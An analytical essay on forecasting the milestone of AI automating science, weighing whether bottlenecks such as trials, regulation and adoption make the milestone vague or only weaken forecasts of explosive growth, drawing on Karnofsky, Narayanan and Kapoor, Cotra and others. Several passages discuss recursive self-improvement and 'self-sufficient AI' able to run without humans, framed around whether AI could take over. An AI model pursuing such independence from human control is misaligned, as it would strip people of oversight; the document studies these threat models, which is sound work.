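# Do bottlenecks undermine the milestone of automated science, or only the forecast that growth will follow?

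## Science-automation milestones and the two bottleneck objections

A forecast about advanced AI needs an event to put a date on. The most familiar is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Other forecasters use a narrower event, the science-automation milestone, which is the point at which AI can do the work that advances science and technology. They usually expect research to speed up after that, new technologies to arrive sooner, and the economy to grow at unprecedented rates.

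Critics answer that science requires more than thinking. Experiments take time, patients have to enrol in trials, regulators have to read applications, and firms are slow to change how they work. Critics say these bottlenecks undermine the milestone, which could mean either of two things. One is that "automating science" is too vague for anyone to say when it has happened. The other is that the milestone is clear enough but would not bring the boom that forecasters expect. Critics cite the same bottlenecks for both objections, so it is easy to argue for one and believe one has established the other.

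### Why forecasters chose science

The best-known version of the milestone comes from an August 2021 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes AI that can essentially take over "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". Karnofsky called this PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.

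PASTA can consist of many AI systems. Karnofsky expected such systems to spread into research over time, each with its own uses and revenue. One might write papers while another checks them for errors, and "manager" systems might divide up the work. PASTA exists once some set of these systems can do all the work of advancing science and technology that used to require a human.

He didn't make AGI the target because he thought the debate over it carried "unnecessary baggage", and that something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history. The idea goes back at least to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which explains "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI might lack many human abilities. A system that could read the scientific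 literature, form hypotheses and design experiments to test them might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whether or not it could do most other jobs. Choosing science as the target therefore means starting with the kind of change that matters, then looking for the least that AI would have to do to cause it.

Karnofsky argues that research in particular would have that effect because the world is short of minds. In *The Duplicator* (July 2021), he imagines a machine that makes instant copies of people. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could pursue all the experiments that the original has no time for, and could also take up physics and computer science. The copies would do more than add labour, because people have ideas, ideas raise productivity, higher productivity supports more people, and the extra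 people have more ideas.

Karnofsky gives a toy example. A hundred people make 100 units of goods, every 10 units are enough to make one more copy of a person, and each year's ideas raise productivity by 5 percent. A year later, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total, which is enough for about 11.5 more copies instead of 10. Output grows by 15.5 percent in the first year and about 16 percent in the next, and the rate keeps rising. This acceleration happens because higher output adds more people, and it disappears if the population instead grows at a fixed rate.

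On this account, the loop existed until the last few centuries. More output led to more children, and growth sped up over the long run. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, more output no longer led to a larger population, and growth settled at a roughly constant pace. Karnofsky notes that whether the historical data fit this account is open to dispute. He also notes that ideas may get harder to find, in which case adding researchers speeds up progress only if their number grows faster than the difficulty does.

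PASTA would close the loop again, with AI systems in place of children. Karnofsky says today's computers help with research but cannot do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently, so the slow growth of the human population still limits innovation. AI systems that could do those things could copy themselves, run at different speeds and work on building better and cheaper successors. The growth he has in mind is what *This Can't Go On* calls an "explosion", in which the economy doubles every year or faster, compared with about every 35 years at 2 percent annual growth.

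### From a date to faster growth

A bottleneck is a step in a process that does not speed up when the other steps do, and so limits the pace of the whole. If an airport has only one security lane, opening twenty more check-in desks does not get passengers through the airport faster, because they reach the security queue sooner but wait in it longer.

Karnofsky's own argument is therefore a bottleneck argument. Minds are the narrow place, and AI widens it. His critics mostly do not deny that minds are scarce. They say that other narrow places lie just behind this one, and whether they are right depends on where in the process one looks. The forecast is a chain:

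1. AI reaches the milestone by some date.
2. Research then goes faster.
3. Faster research produces new technology faster.
4. New technology raises economic growth.

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky (2021) put the chance of the first step, the arrival of something sufficiently like PASTA, at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These estimates don't cover the later steps in the chain, each of which needs its own argument.

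Bottlenecks can delay the science-automation milestone itself, depending on what AI systems must be able to do to reach it. Suppose future systems are working on a drug for malaria. They can read every paper on the parasite and propose ten thousand molecules, but the milestone might also require them to pipette, breed mosquitoes and persuade a hospital to take part in a trial. If its definition includes these among the human activities needed for progress, each of them can delay the date.

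Even if AI reaches the milestone, experiments would still limit the speed of research. Parasites grow at their own speed, and a study of whether a treatment lasts for two years takes two years. Research on AI itself is less limited in this way, since much of it happens on computers, but it has bottlenecks too. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) mention limits on computing power and money, the need for data that only real-world interaction can supply, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They also claim, in passing, that producing new findings is not what holds science back. If that is true, even a large increase in findings would do little to speed up scientific progress.

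A scientific finding needs further work before it becomes a technology. If a molecule kills a parasite in a dish, researchers still have to show that it is safe in people, regulators have to approve it, and someone has to work out how to make it by the tonne. Sceptics raise this objection, and Karnofsky himself later granted, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, that automating 99 percent of the necessary work might leave progress held up by the last 1 percent.

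The link from technology to growth is the one Narayanan and Kapoor challenge most forcefully. AI raises output only where people adopt it, and adoption requires useful products, trained staff, reorganised firms, and laws and norms that fit. These changes took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They point out that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3 percent a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. They also say the internet barely affected GDP. They expect the weakest sector to limit long-run growth, so a revolution in drug discovery would do little for an economy that still builds houses and railways at the old speed.

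Karnofsky's chain forms a loop, so these delays do not simply add up. More output is supposed to fund more AI researchers, who then speed up the next round of research. A delay late in the chain, such as in building factories or power stations, can therefore slow research too. How much it slows the whole loop has to be calculated, and depends on how easily the fast parts can substitute for the slow ones.

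### Two objections

The definitional objection is that "automating science" does not refer to a well-defined capability. The predictive objection is that we could not infer from reaching the milestone that progress or growth will accelerate.

The same fact, such as the length of the malaria trial, can support either objection. Someone who presses the definitional objection suspects that there is no good answer to whether running the trial is part of the science that AI is supposed to automate. If the trial is excluded, the milestone covers only part of science, and if it is included, the milestone depends on hospitals and ethics boards as much as on AI. Someone who presses the predictive objection can accept whichever answer the forecaster chooses, because the trial still takes two years and the drug doesn't arrive until it ends.

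Narayanan and Kapoor raise versions of both objections in one essay, though about AGI rather than science in particular. They argue that the atomic bomb made sense as the goal of the Manhattan Project because an explosion left no doubt about whether the project had reached its goal, and because the bomb had an immediate effect on the world. They deny that AGI will have either property. The first denial is close to the definitional objection but not quite the same, since a capability could be definite and still be hard to observe. For example, a safe is either easy to crack or not, even if no one has tried. The second denial is a strong form of the predictive objection.

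The two objections are independent, because a vague notion can be a good guide to what comes next and an exact one can be a poor guide, as two examples from outside AI show. "It looks like rain" is vague, since nobody can say how grey a sky has to be before it counts, yet people who take an umbrella because of it are mostly glad they did. An eighteenth birthday is a milestone exact to the day, but it predicts very little about whether a particular teenager will behave more sensibly next month than last month.

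A forecaster who replaces "automating science" with a careful checklist has answered only the definitional objection, since completing the checklist may still not predict faster growth. A critic who shows that growth would stay at 2 percent after AI had taken over every laboratory has not shown that the milestone is meaningless. If anything, he has assumed that it is meaningful, because his claim makes sense only if there is some fact about when AI has taken over the laboratories. Someone who wants to hold both objections has to argue first that the milestone has no clear meaning, and then that it fails to predict acceleration on each clear meaning one might give it.

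If the definitional objection is right, a date for the milestone is meaningless, because nothing would settle whether the forecast had come true. If only the predictive objection is right, the date stands but its implications change. Vagueness comes in degrees, though. A definition that leaves the date uncertain by six months does little harm to a forecast about 2060, while one that fits 2030 and 2090 equally well leaves no meaningful forecast.

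### Capability, deployment and outcome

Part of the confusion arises because a milestone of this sort can be defined in three ways, and bottlenecks undermine each one differently.

A capability definition concerns what an AI system could do if people used it. Karnofsky offered one in 2016, counting an AI as transformative if it could, unaided, perform all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He added that such systems would not necessarily work alone, since human scientists might well keep working alongside them, and the two together might make faster progress than the systems alone.

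A deployment definition concerns what AI systems do in the world, including physical and institutional work. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of medical research, where whether AI working on its own can outperform a researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this, so AI cannot fill the role however clever it becomes. They conclude that a definition based on outperforming people at their jobs describes the state of the world rather than a property of the AI system.

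An outcome definition defines AI by what it brings about. Examples are "AI that brings about a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution" and "AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast".

Suppose that in 2035 AI systems can do everything a drug researcher does, in 2042 hospitals and regulators let them do it, and in 2050 new medicines start to arrive at twice the old rate. A forecaster who defines the milestone by capability should predict 2035, one who defines it by deployment should predict 2042, and one who defines it by outcome, as a doubling in the rate of new medicines, should predict 2050. All three may expect the same future. Slow regulation doesn't change the date under the capability definition, but it weakens the inference from the milestone to faster progress. Under the other two definitions, it delays the milestone. The predictive objection doesn't apply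 to the outcome definition, because that definition already includes the acceleration. But a forecaster who uses it has to predict every step leading to the acceleration before naming a year.

PASTA does not fit neatly into any one of the three. The systems "can" automate the work, which suggests a capability. The work covers all the human activities needed for progress, including those at the hospital and perhaps the regulator. "Speed up" refers to a result but doesn't give its size.

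## The case that automating science is not a well-defined capability

The definition of PASTA mixes ability with result, so it is open to an argument that Narayanan and Kapoor made about AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*. The argument applies to science almost unchanged, because definitions of AGI often contain the same mixture and one of their main examples is a scientist. If the argument is right, nobody could say that AI had automated science until long after it happened.

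### No explosion to look for

The atomic bomb was a good milestone because it had an immediate effect and nobody could doubt that the milestone had been reached. The definitional objection rests on the second feature, while the first matters mostly to the predictive objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote soon after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use software tools while it reasoned. Some well-informed people thought o3 was AGI, and others thought it a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the two groups had different kinds of work in mind, because a generally able model is close to being a useful product in some fields and far from it in others. In science, a mathematician and a malaria researcher could study the same system and reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken, because a new drug has to be tested in patients, whereas a proof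 only has to be checked.

Nobody disputed whether the atomic bomb had gone off, but people can dispute whether an AI system has reached a milestone even when they agree on its definition. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met this definition. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine.

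### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern AI's effects on the world, its internal workings, or its performance under controlled conditions. OpenAI's definition concerns effects. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "potentially very useful", because AI that met it would unquestionably matter. But because the definition describes the world rather than the AI system, they say that testing a system for it in a laboratory would be a "category error".

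The same goes for AI that does the work of science. Suppose two countries run identical copies of one system. The first gives it laboratory robots, patient records and a research budget, while the second only lets it answer questions. Ten years later, AI has automated much of the first country's science and little of the second's, even though the copies are still identical. An engineer studying the system on release day could not have predicted this result, because it depended on what the two countries would decide. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think we can only judge in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

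Some definitions depend on a system's internal workings, such as whether it understands causes or reasons as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside because internal workings are hard to observe and because they expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is humanlike in every respect. Karnofsky would presumably agree, since PASTA doesn't have to think like a human scientist.

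That leaves benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Developers can run them before release, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers then build systems that score well without being useful. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark from realistic job tasks, with help from hundreds of experts. Models matched those experts shortly after the benchmark's release, but the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the benchmark is flawed. The muted effects are weaker evidence of a flaw than they seem, because slow adoption would also produce them, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect adoption to take decades.

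Narayanan offered better evidence in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?* An AI agent that scores 70 percent may succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. A laboratory could delegate much more to the first agent than to the second, yet none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes them. When the team measured models released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Existing benchmarks clearly omit an important part of performance, but the team was able to measure it. That is a reason to build better tests, and it hardly shows that no test could work.

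An alternative to artificial tests is to measure real work. Steve Newman, a software engineer, preferred this approach in *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), an essay for the newsletter Second Thoughts, but found a problem with it. Many software projects publish a list of requested improvements, and one could measure what share of them an AI system can handle. Once people use the system, though, it clears the requests it can handle and leaves the ones it can't, so its score stays near zero however good it becomes. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting". Research could have the same problem. If AI takes over statistics and literature reviews, scientists will spend their time on the work it does badly, and a survey of how they spend that time will make AI look no closer to replacing them. This affects measures of partial progress more than it affects PASTA, which is reached only when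 AI can do everything that remains on the list.

### The medical researcher

The argument's most concrete example is the medical researcher, whose job Narayanan and Kapoor say AI cannot do autonomously because society won't let it experiment on people. "Cannot" here means that AI won't have permission. A surgeon who has lost her licence cannot operate in this sense, though she still knows how. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what society will allow, AI will not take over medical research, but it doesn't follow that AI will lack the skill, or that there is no fact about whether it has the skill.

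They draw nearly the same line elsewhere in the essay. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, which is intrinsic to the AI system. Power is the ability to modify the environment, and people decide how much of it to grant. They use this distinction to criticise Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose definition of "powerful AI" includes both abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and things that people would have to permit, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. In a clinical trial, choosing the question, designing the trial and interpreting the results take capability, while enrolling patients also takes power. A forecaster can define the milestone by capabilities alone, provided that he says so.

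The example also depends on the word "autonomously". Human researchers can't run large trials autonomously either. An ethics committee has to approve the plan, and nurses give the injections. If AI wrote the plan and sent it to the same committee, society would keep its veto, and AI might still do everything the researcher used to do. Perhaps a person should always be legally liable for the trial, but few people would count that liability as part of the science.

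The essay's better argument is that we may have to let AI run a trial to find out whether it can. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can simulate the messiness of real work well enough, and they say we won't know whether AI could automate that work even in theory until it has spread everywhere. This seems right for some research, since a simulated hospital contains only the surprises its designers thought of. But "everywhere" is too strong. Employers are also unsure what new researchers can do, and they find out gradually by giving them a small study before a large one. We could learn about AI in the same way, long before it had spread to every hospital, though not on the day of its release.

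### Laws that arrive too late

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez made a parallel argument in September 2025 about proposals to ban AGI. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, she objects to bans on whatever AI could lead to human extinction, because a law that defines the offence only by its outcome cannot apply until that outcome has occurred, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The phrase "could lead to" describes a risk, which a regulator might try to assess beforehand, but the regulator would have no particular feature of the system to check.

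Hernandez points out that lawmakers in other fields regulate the steps that come before a harm. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security whether or not anyone has broken in. Nuclear arms control uses quantities inspectors can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. She wants an AGI ban to specify precursors in the same way, and gives the ability to replicate autonomously as an example.

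Extinction is useless to a legislator as a trigger for action because it comes too late, even though few events would be less ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about hindsight shows that outcome definitions of AGI have the same fault, and it supports their practical claim that a company's announcement of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. A forecast can still use an outcome that is identified only afterward, because a forecast doesn't have to trigger anything. Economists forecast recessions, for example, even though the committee that dates American recessions didn't announce until December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier.

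In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) asked which problems with a ban would be fatal, and whether a fuzzy definition of AGI is really one of them when courts use fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernandez, who was also answering this post, replies that society can survive a wrong decision between murder and manslaughter, whereas AI companies would exploit every gap in an AGI ban. In the discussion of *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome*, a commenter mentions an American law that its supporters called a ban on assault rifles. Despite that loose name, the law's text was exact about details such as magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Lawmakers can evidently turn a loose idea into a precise rule, although the rule may not capture everything they had in mind.

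Forecasters face a version of Hernandez's problem, though with less at stake than courts. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare a near-future system to be AGI, and a company could exploit a loose definition of automated science in the same way.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

This shows that a laboratory test can't settle whether the world meets a deployment definition, not that the definition is indeterminate. We could find out whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work by surveying the work. The survey would be slow and expensive, and we would have to decide what counts as "most", but the question would have an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, since they call OpenAI's definition useful and leave it to hindsight to judge whether it has been met, which would make little sense if the question had no answer.

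Their later statements also support this. In *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, a seminar at Stanford in May, Narayanan (2026) called the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously". In his July keynote he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own better successors, is achievable in the lab but would not immediately put people out of work. He also agreed with the claim that AGI is already here, if it means that today's models already have the economic potential and the remaining barriers lie outside the lab. These objections are about what will happen, and in making them he assumes that we know roughly which capability we are talking about. He and Kapoor have not withdrawn the earlier essay, and they still listed it among their foundational work in August 2026.

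The keynote raises the definitional objection once, using the example of a company that announces its AI has built its own successor. Narayanan says this might mean that a language model proposed thousands of small changes, tested them automatically and kept those that worked, which he calls glorified hyperparameter search (the automatic tuning of a model's settings). Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. "Automating science" can mean equally different things, so two forecasters could give dates decades apart only because they define the phrase differently.

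This is a real fault in the phrase, but a forecaster can fix it by saying which end of the range they mean. Narayanan's own team is already testing a specific capability between the two ends. It gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have solved, but whose solution they haven't yet made public. Those researchers then judge the result. Narayanan and Kapoor also called in 2025 for early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement, in case they are wrong to doubt it. Such a system would have to detect something before the consequences arrive, so they must think that at least one part of automated science might have observable signs.

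### Whether science includes understanding

The keynote also raises an objection that no choice of threshold would answer. Narayanan says that visions of "automating science" wrongly treat problem solving as the point of science, when human understanding is central to why we do it. If he is right, AI could not automate all of science however capable it became, just as you can't pay someone else to learn French for you.

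*Scientific Discovery*, a 1987 book described in the Cosmos Institute's *Science Needs Scientists*, proposed the opposite view, that discovery breaks down into problem-solving tasks and computers can therefore automate it. The physicist Mario Krenn has built programs that do something similar, and they have designed experiments that no human physicist could find. Krenn and Champion (2026) report that it usually takes weeks to understand why such a design works. They wanted AI to help with the understanding too, but could not begin because they could not consistently spell out what scientific understanding is. They turned to a philosopher's book on the subject.

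*Automating science* (2026), an essay from a French biophysics laboratory, discusses why we do science before considering what to automate. Karnofsky could answer that his interest is in technology and growth. Aspirin relieved patients' pain for some seventy years before anyone worked out how. If AI systems can build on one another's discoveries, technology might advance quickly while human understanding falls behind. It is debatable whether that would count as science, but saying that PASTA automates technological progress instead would not change the forecast.

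### How much blur a forecast can bear

Even a careful definition will have cases that nobody can classify. Cotra concedes that AGI is a vague term and proposes replacing it with "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She admits that this term will probably have an "ambiguous period" too, when AI does most of the research and many robots are at work, but people still do odd jobs and no one is sure how much the AI systems depend on them.

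The definitional objection has most force against people who think automated science is imminent. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of fifty years. If it were unclear for three or four years whether the milestone had been reached, most of that disagreement would remain. But for someone who expects the milestone in two years, the unclear period would be longer than the wait. Cotra similarly writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that when a forecaster expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

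Cotra also concedes that we won't easily be able to tell when AI first becomes able to carry on AI research without people, because nobody would bother to hand the work over to systems that could barely do it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but they think a milestone that depends on deployment comes too late to be of practical use. Cotra calls the dependence "a feature rather than a bug", because people who disagree about how quickly companies will let AI take over its own production really do disagree about the future, and a milestone that ignored deployment would hide that.

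## The case that counting experiments and institutions makes the milestone definite

A defender of the milestone can agree that medical research needs technicians, hospital beds and signatures, and reply that an AI system that only produces ideas hasn't automated medical research. If technicians still have to test the ten thousand molecules that the malaria system proposes, progress depends on work that only people do, so the milestone hasn't been reached. The critic has found something AI can't do yet, but it is clear what AI would have to do. Similarly, a car that needs a human driver at roundabouts isn't driverless, but "driverless" still has a clear meaning.

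Critics sometimes supply the requirements for the milestone. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, dismisses the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. He says a system would also have to improve its training and its hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Bentley offers these requirements as reasons for doubt, but they also give forecasters a fairly clear description of what they should be trying to date.

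Whether PASTA already includes such work depends on how much "all of the human activities" covers. Laboratory work is certainly among the activities that, as Karnofsky puts it, "formerly required a human". But one of his illustrations suggests a narrower reading. He imagines training an AI on a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", where the moves include downloading papers, writing instructions for new experiments and designing manufacturing processes. These are all desk work, and an AI that mastered them could leave the experiments to people. He calls the game wildly impractical and offers it only as a starting intuition, so the general wording should count for more, but it is understandable that some readers pictured a brilliant scientist who works only at a computer.

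### The last 1 percent

In his post on the weak point of his series, Karnofsky says he still thinks a dramatic acceleration would follow if AI automated literally everything needed for scientific and technological advancement. But he accepts the criticism that the last 1 percent could hold up progress as "about right", and says that forecasting the milestone means forecasting something "pretty extreme". Humans could keep only a small and limited set of tasks.

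How much the last 1 percent matters depends on what the percentage measures. If a project takes a hundred days and AI does ninety-nine days' worth of it instantly, the project takes one day, and research is a hundred times faster even though a person still does the last day's work. But if a four-year project has a hundred tasks and AI instantly does all of them except a two-year trial, the project still takes two years, and research is only twice as fast. Karnofsky's worry makes sense if the leftover tasks are slow, like the trial.

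He mentions several ways AI could fall short. For example, it might propose experiments but be unable to run them, like the malaria system. A robot that could pipette as well as a technician would close part of that gap, but AI will not have reached the milestone until the whole gap is closed.

AI might instead run the experiments but fail to get regulatory clearance for them, perhaps because a regulator won't consider an application unless a person has signed it. The laboratory then has to employ someone to get clearance, so some of the work still requires a human.

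Karnofsky also considers AI systems that match humans intellectually but aren't instinctively trusted, and he suspects that some survey respondents were imagining such systems. For example, a hospital might decline to enrol patients in a trial until a professor had vouched for the AI's plan. She might add nothing to the science, but she would still be doing something that progress needs, because the trial couldn't start without her.

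Waiting for results is a different problem, which Karnofsky says would remain even if AI could do everything humans do. When a researcher leaves parasites to grow over a weekend, AI could check the dish for her, but the parasites would still need the weekend to grow. AI could therefore reach the milestone and still need two years for a two-year trial. Such waits are a reason to doubt that progress will speed up much afterwards, and how strong a reason depends on how much of research consists of them. They don't make "automating science" unclear or show that AI has failed to do it.

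Karnofsky's wording blurs the difference between automating an activity and speeding it up. He admits that he hasn't spelled out how each necessary activity, "including running experiments and waiting for them to finish", could be done in a quick or automated way. Automating pipetting may well make it faster, but the only question about waiting is how long it takes, and replacing people doesn't shorten it. Researchers would need a different experiment, such as a simulation good enough to replace a clinical trial, or a blood test that shows after a month whether a treatment's effect will last. So his forecast depends on shorter experiments as well as automated ones.

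Some waits depend on people, as when an application waits ten months for a regulator to read it. A defender has to decide whether that reading is one of the activities AI must take over. If it is, AI doesn't reach the milestone until it can do the regulator's job too. If it isn't, the ten months are like the parasites' weekend and count only against the prediction of faster progress. Either choice gives a clear answer, but Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify which to make.

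### Taking the people away

People can dispute what belongs on any list of activities. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) avoids the list by asking whether AI systems and their equipment could carry on if the people were gone.

Her account in Planned Obsolescence shows how much this demands. To keep running, the AI systems would have to operate robots that repair power stations and data centers. At first they might fit more copies of themselves on the same chips by improving their code. Eventually they would run out of such improvements and have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new sources of power. As materials ran short, they would need new science to find substitutes. An AI that only wrote papers would stop running as soon as the electricity failed. The test also covers jobs that nobody thought to list, because the system stops if no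 one does them.

AI systems could have the necessary abilities and still fail the test. Suppose AI could run power stations through robots, but people had kept doing the work themselves. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not manage to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra calls this dependence on deployment a feature rather than a bug. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the abilities exist. She argues that AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and that they can take over the work of any supplier that is slow to automate.

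In their conversation, Lee offers a counterexample to Cotra's case for fast adoption. Six years ago he watched sidewalk robots deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough. However, lunch deliveries have thin margins, while AI companies want more chips than factories can make, so Cotra's case is stronger in chipmaking than in lunch delivery. It is weaker in hospitals, which are far more regulated than AI companies.

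In another Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra uses the same test to define three thresholds for any sector of the economy. She points out that in every major sector so far, removing the people would cut output by 100 percent. Removing the machines from farming might also cut the harvest by well over 90 percent. The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because most of the harvest depends on having both people and machines.

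Suppose people and AI together make 100 units of progress a year in some field. AI reaches what Cotra calls adequacy when it could make any progress on its own, even 1 unit. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people would, for example if AI alone could make 45 units and people alone only 40. It reaches supremacy when it could make more than 100 units alone, because the people now hold it back, as they would a chess computer today.

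Her definition of fully automated AI research falls between parity and supremacy. Research counts as fully automated if firing the leading AI company's whole technical staff would slow its technical progress by less than 25 percent, so AI alone would have to make more than 75 units. She admits that the 25 percent is arbitrary, but an arbitrary threshold can still be definite, as a voting age of eighteen is.

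Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power stations, and so gets six milestones. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. She guesses parity would take another couple of years, and supremacy up to a year after that. AI production comes later, because companies have to put AI into enough places and build enough machines for it to operate.

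Waiting barely affects whether AI passes these tests, because the same waits slow the field with or without people. Suppose people and AI together bring five malaria drugs through trials in a decade, people alone would bring four, and AI alone would also bring five. Removing the people would lose no drugs and removing the AI would lose one, so AI has passed parity even though it adds only one drug a decade. Cotra expects parity in AI research to speed up AI progress enormously, because it would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands, but that prediction isn't part of the definition of parity.

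The test also depends on which people are removed. Regulators could still refuse an application if only the researchers were removed, but not if everyone were. Removing everyone suits Cotra's purpose, because her professional interest is in whether AI could take over the world. It is a poor test of whether AI can bring a drug to patients, because it removes the patients too. For medicine, the sensible version removes only the researchers.

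### Being able to and being allowed to

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines R&D automatability as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. It adds that this "does not imply automation", because regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed in research. Similarly, manufacturers sold push-button lifts by about 1900, but many buildings still employed lift operators in the 1950s.

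If an AI system matched a researcher but its computing power cost ten times her salary, it wouldn't meet the definition's condition about cost, and a laboratory would have little reason to buy it. Cotra's adequacy has no such condition. She thinks it possible that tens of thousands of today's agents, writing terrible code for years, would eventually advance AI research a little, which would be enough to count as adequate.

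The milestone applies differently to Karnofsky's examples depending on whether it requires AI to be in a position to do the work or only to be good enough at it.

| What holds AI back | Has AI reached the milestone if it must be in a position to do the work? | Has AI reached it if it only needs the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| It can't run experiments | No | No |
| Regulators won't give a machine clearance | No | Yes |
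| People don't trust it | No | Yes |
| It has to wait for results | Yes | Yes |

Wherever the answer is yes, the obstacle counts only against the prediction of faster progress afterwards.

Cunningham and colleagues also define acceleration separately from automation, because people often treat the two as the same thing. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design even better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' models it might not, because improvements may get harder to find or some other input may run short. They could state this result only because their definition of automatability doesn't include acceleration.

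### Saying which milestone, and why

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, people could use the term loosely and still understand one another. She thinks the best systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Serious people have declared AGI achieved on at least three occasions since April 2025, while others say it is a decade or more away. Toner also observes that AI is now far better at some things than at others, so it may meet different definitions years apart.

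She advises anyone who expects the world to change at some point to name the milestone that will trigger the change, as specifically as possible, and to explain why it will. She suggests fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and self-sufficient AI, which could do without humans. She also suggests AI as adaptable as people, which could destroy jobs on a massive scale. Because each milestone comes with a separate claim about its effects, a critic can accept that AI research will soon be automated and still deny that an explosion will follow.

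The advice also covers which activities to count. A forecaster who expects new medicines should name a milestone that includes trials, while one who expects better AI can leave out experiments on mosquitoes. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project use two milestones, an AI that can take over AI research and an AI that could automate all white-collar work. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, they now expect the first in 2027, but put the chance of the second before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Neither milestone requires physical laboratory work, so we can't infer from either forecast when AI could do the work of a malaria laboratory.

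### A later date

Adding laboratories, factories and permission to the definition makes the milestone more extreme, and probably later. Cotra calls self-sufficient AI "a pretty late milestone" in her exchange with Lee. Lee expects robots to do 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest, and those people would have to be spread around the world. If chipmaking needs a metal from a mine in Chile, and the mine's robots can't do one task, someone has to be there to do it.

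Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, at which a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces could keep an AI population going by following its directions. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He agrees that AI could run everything by directing willing people long before robots could replace them, and he estimates the gap at a decade or more. Changing his definition of the milestone would therefore shift his forecast by at least ten years, even if his beliefs about the technology stayed the same.

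It is also hard to predict when the last stretch of automation will be finished. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when they would handle 99.99 percent. A forecaster who insists on full automation has to make this kind of prediction for every activity on the list, and the date depends on whichever activity is automated last.

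Cotra would like someone to count how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. She guesses that the systems currently depend on tens of millions of people. That number could fall year by year, so forecasters could check it before the systems become fully self-sufficient. She expects one of the weaker milestones to be more directly relevant to policy than full self-sufficiency.

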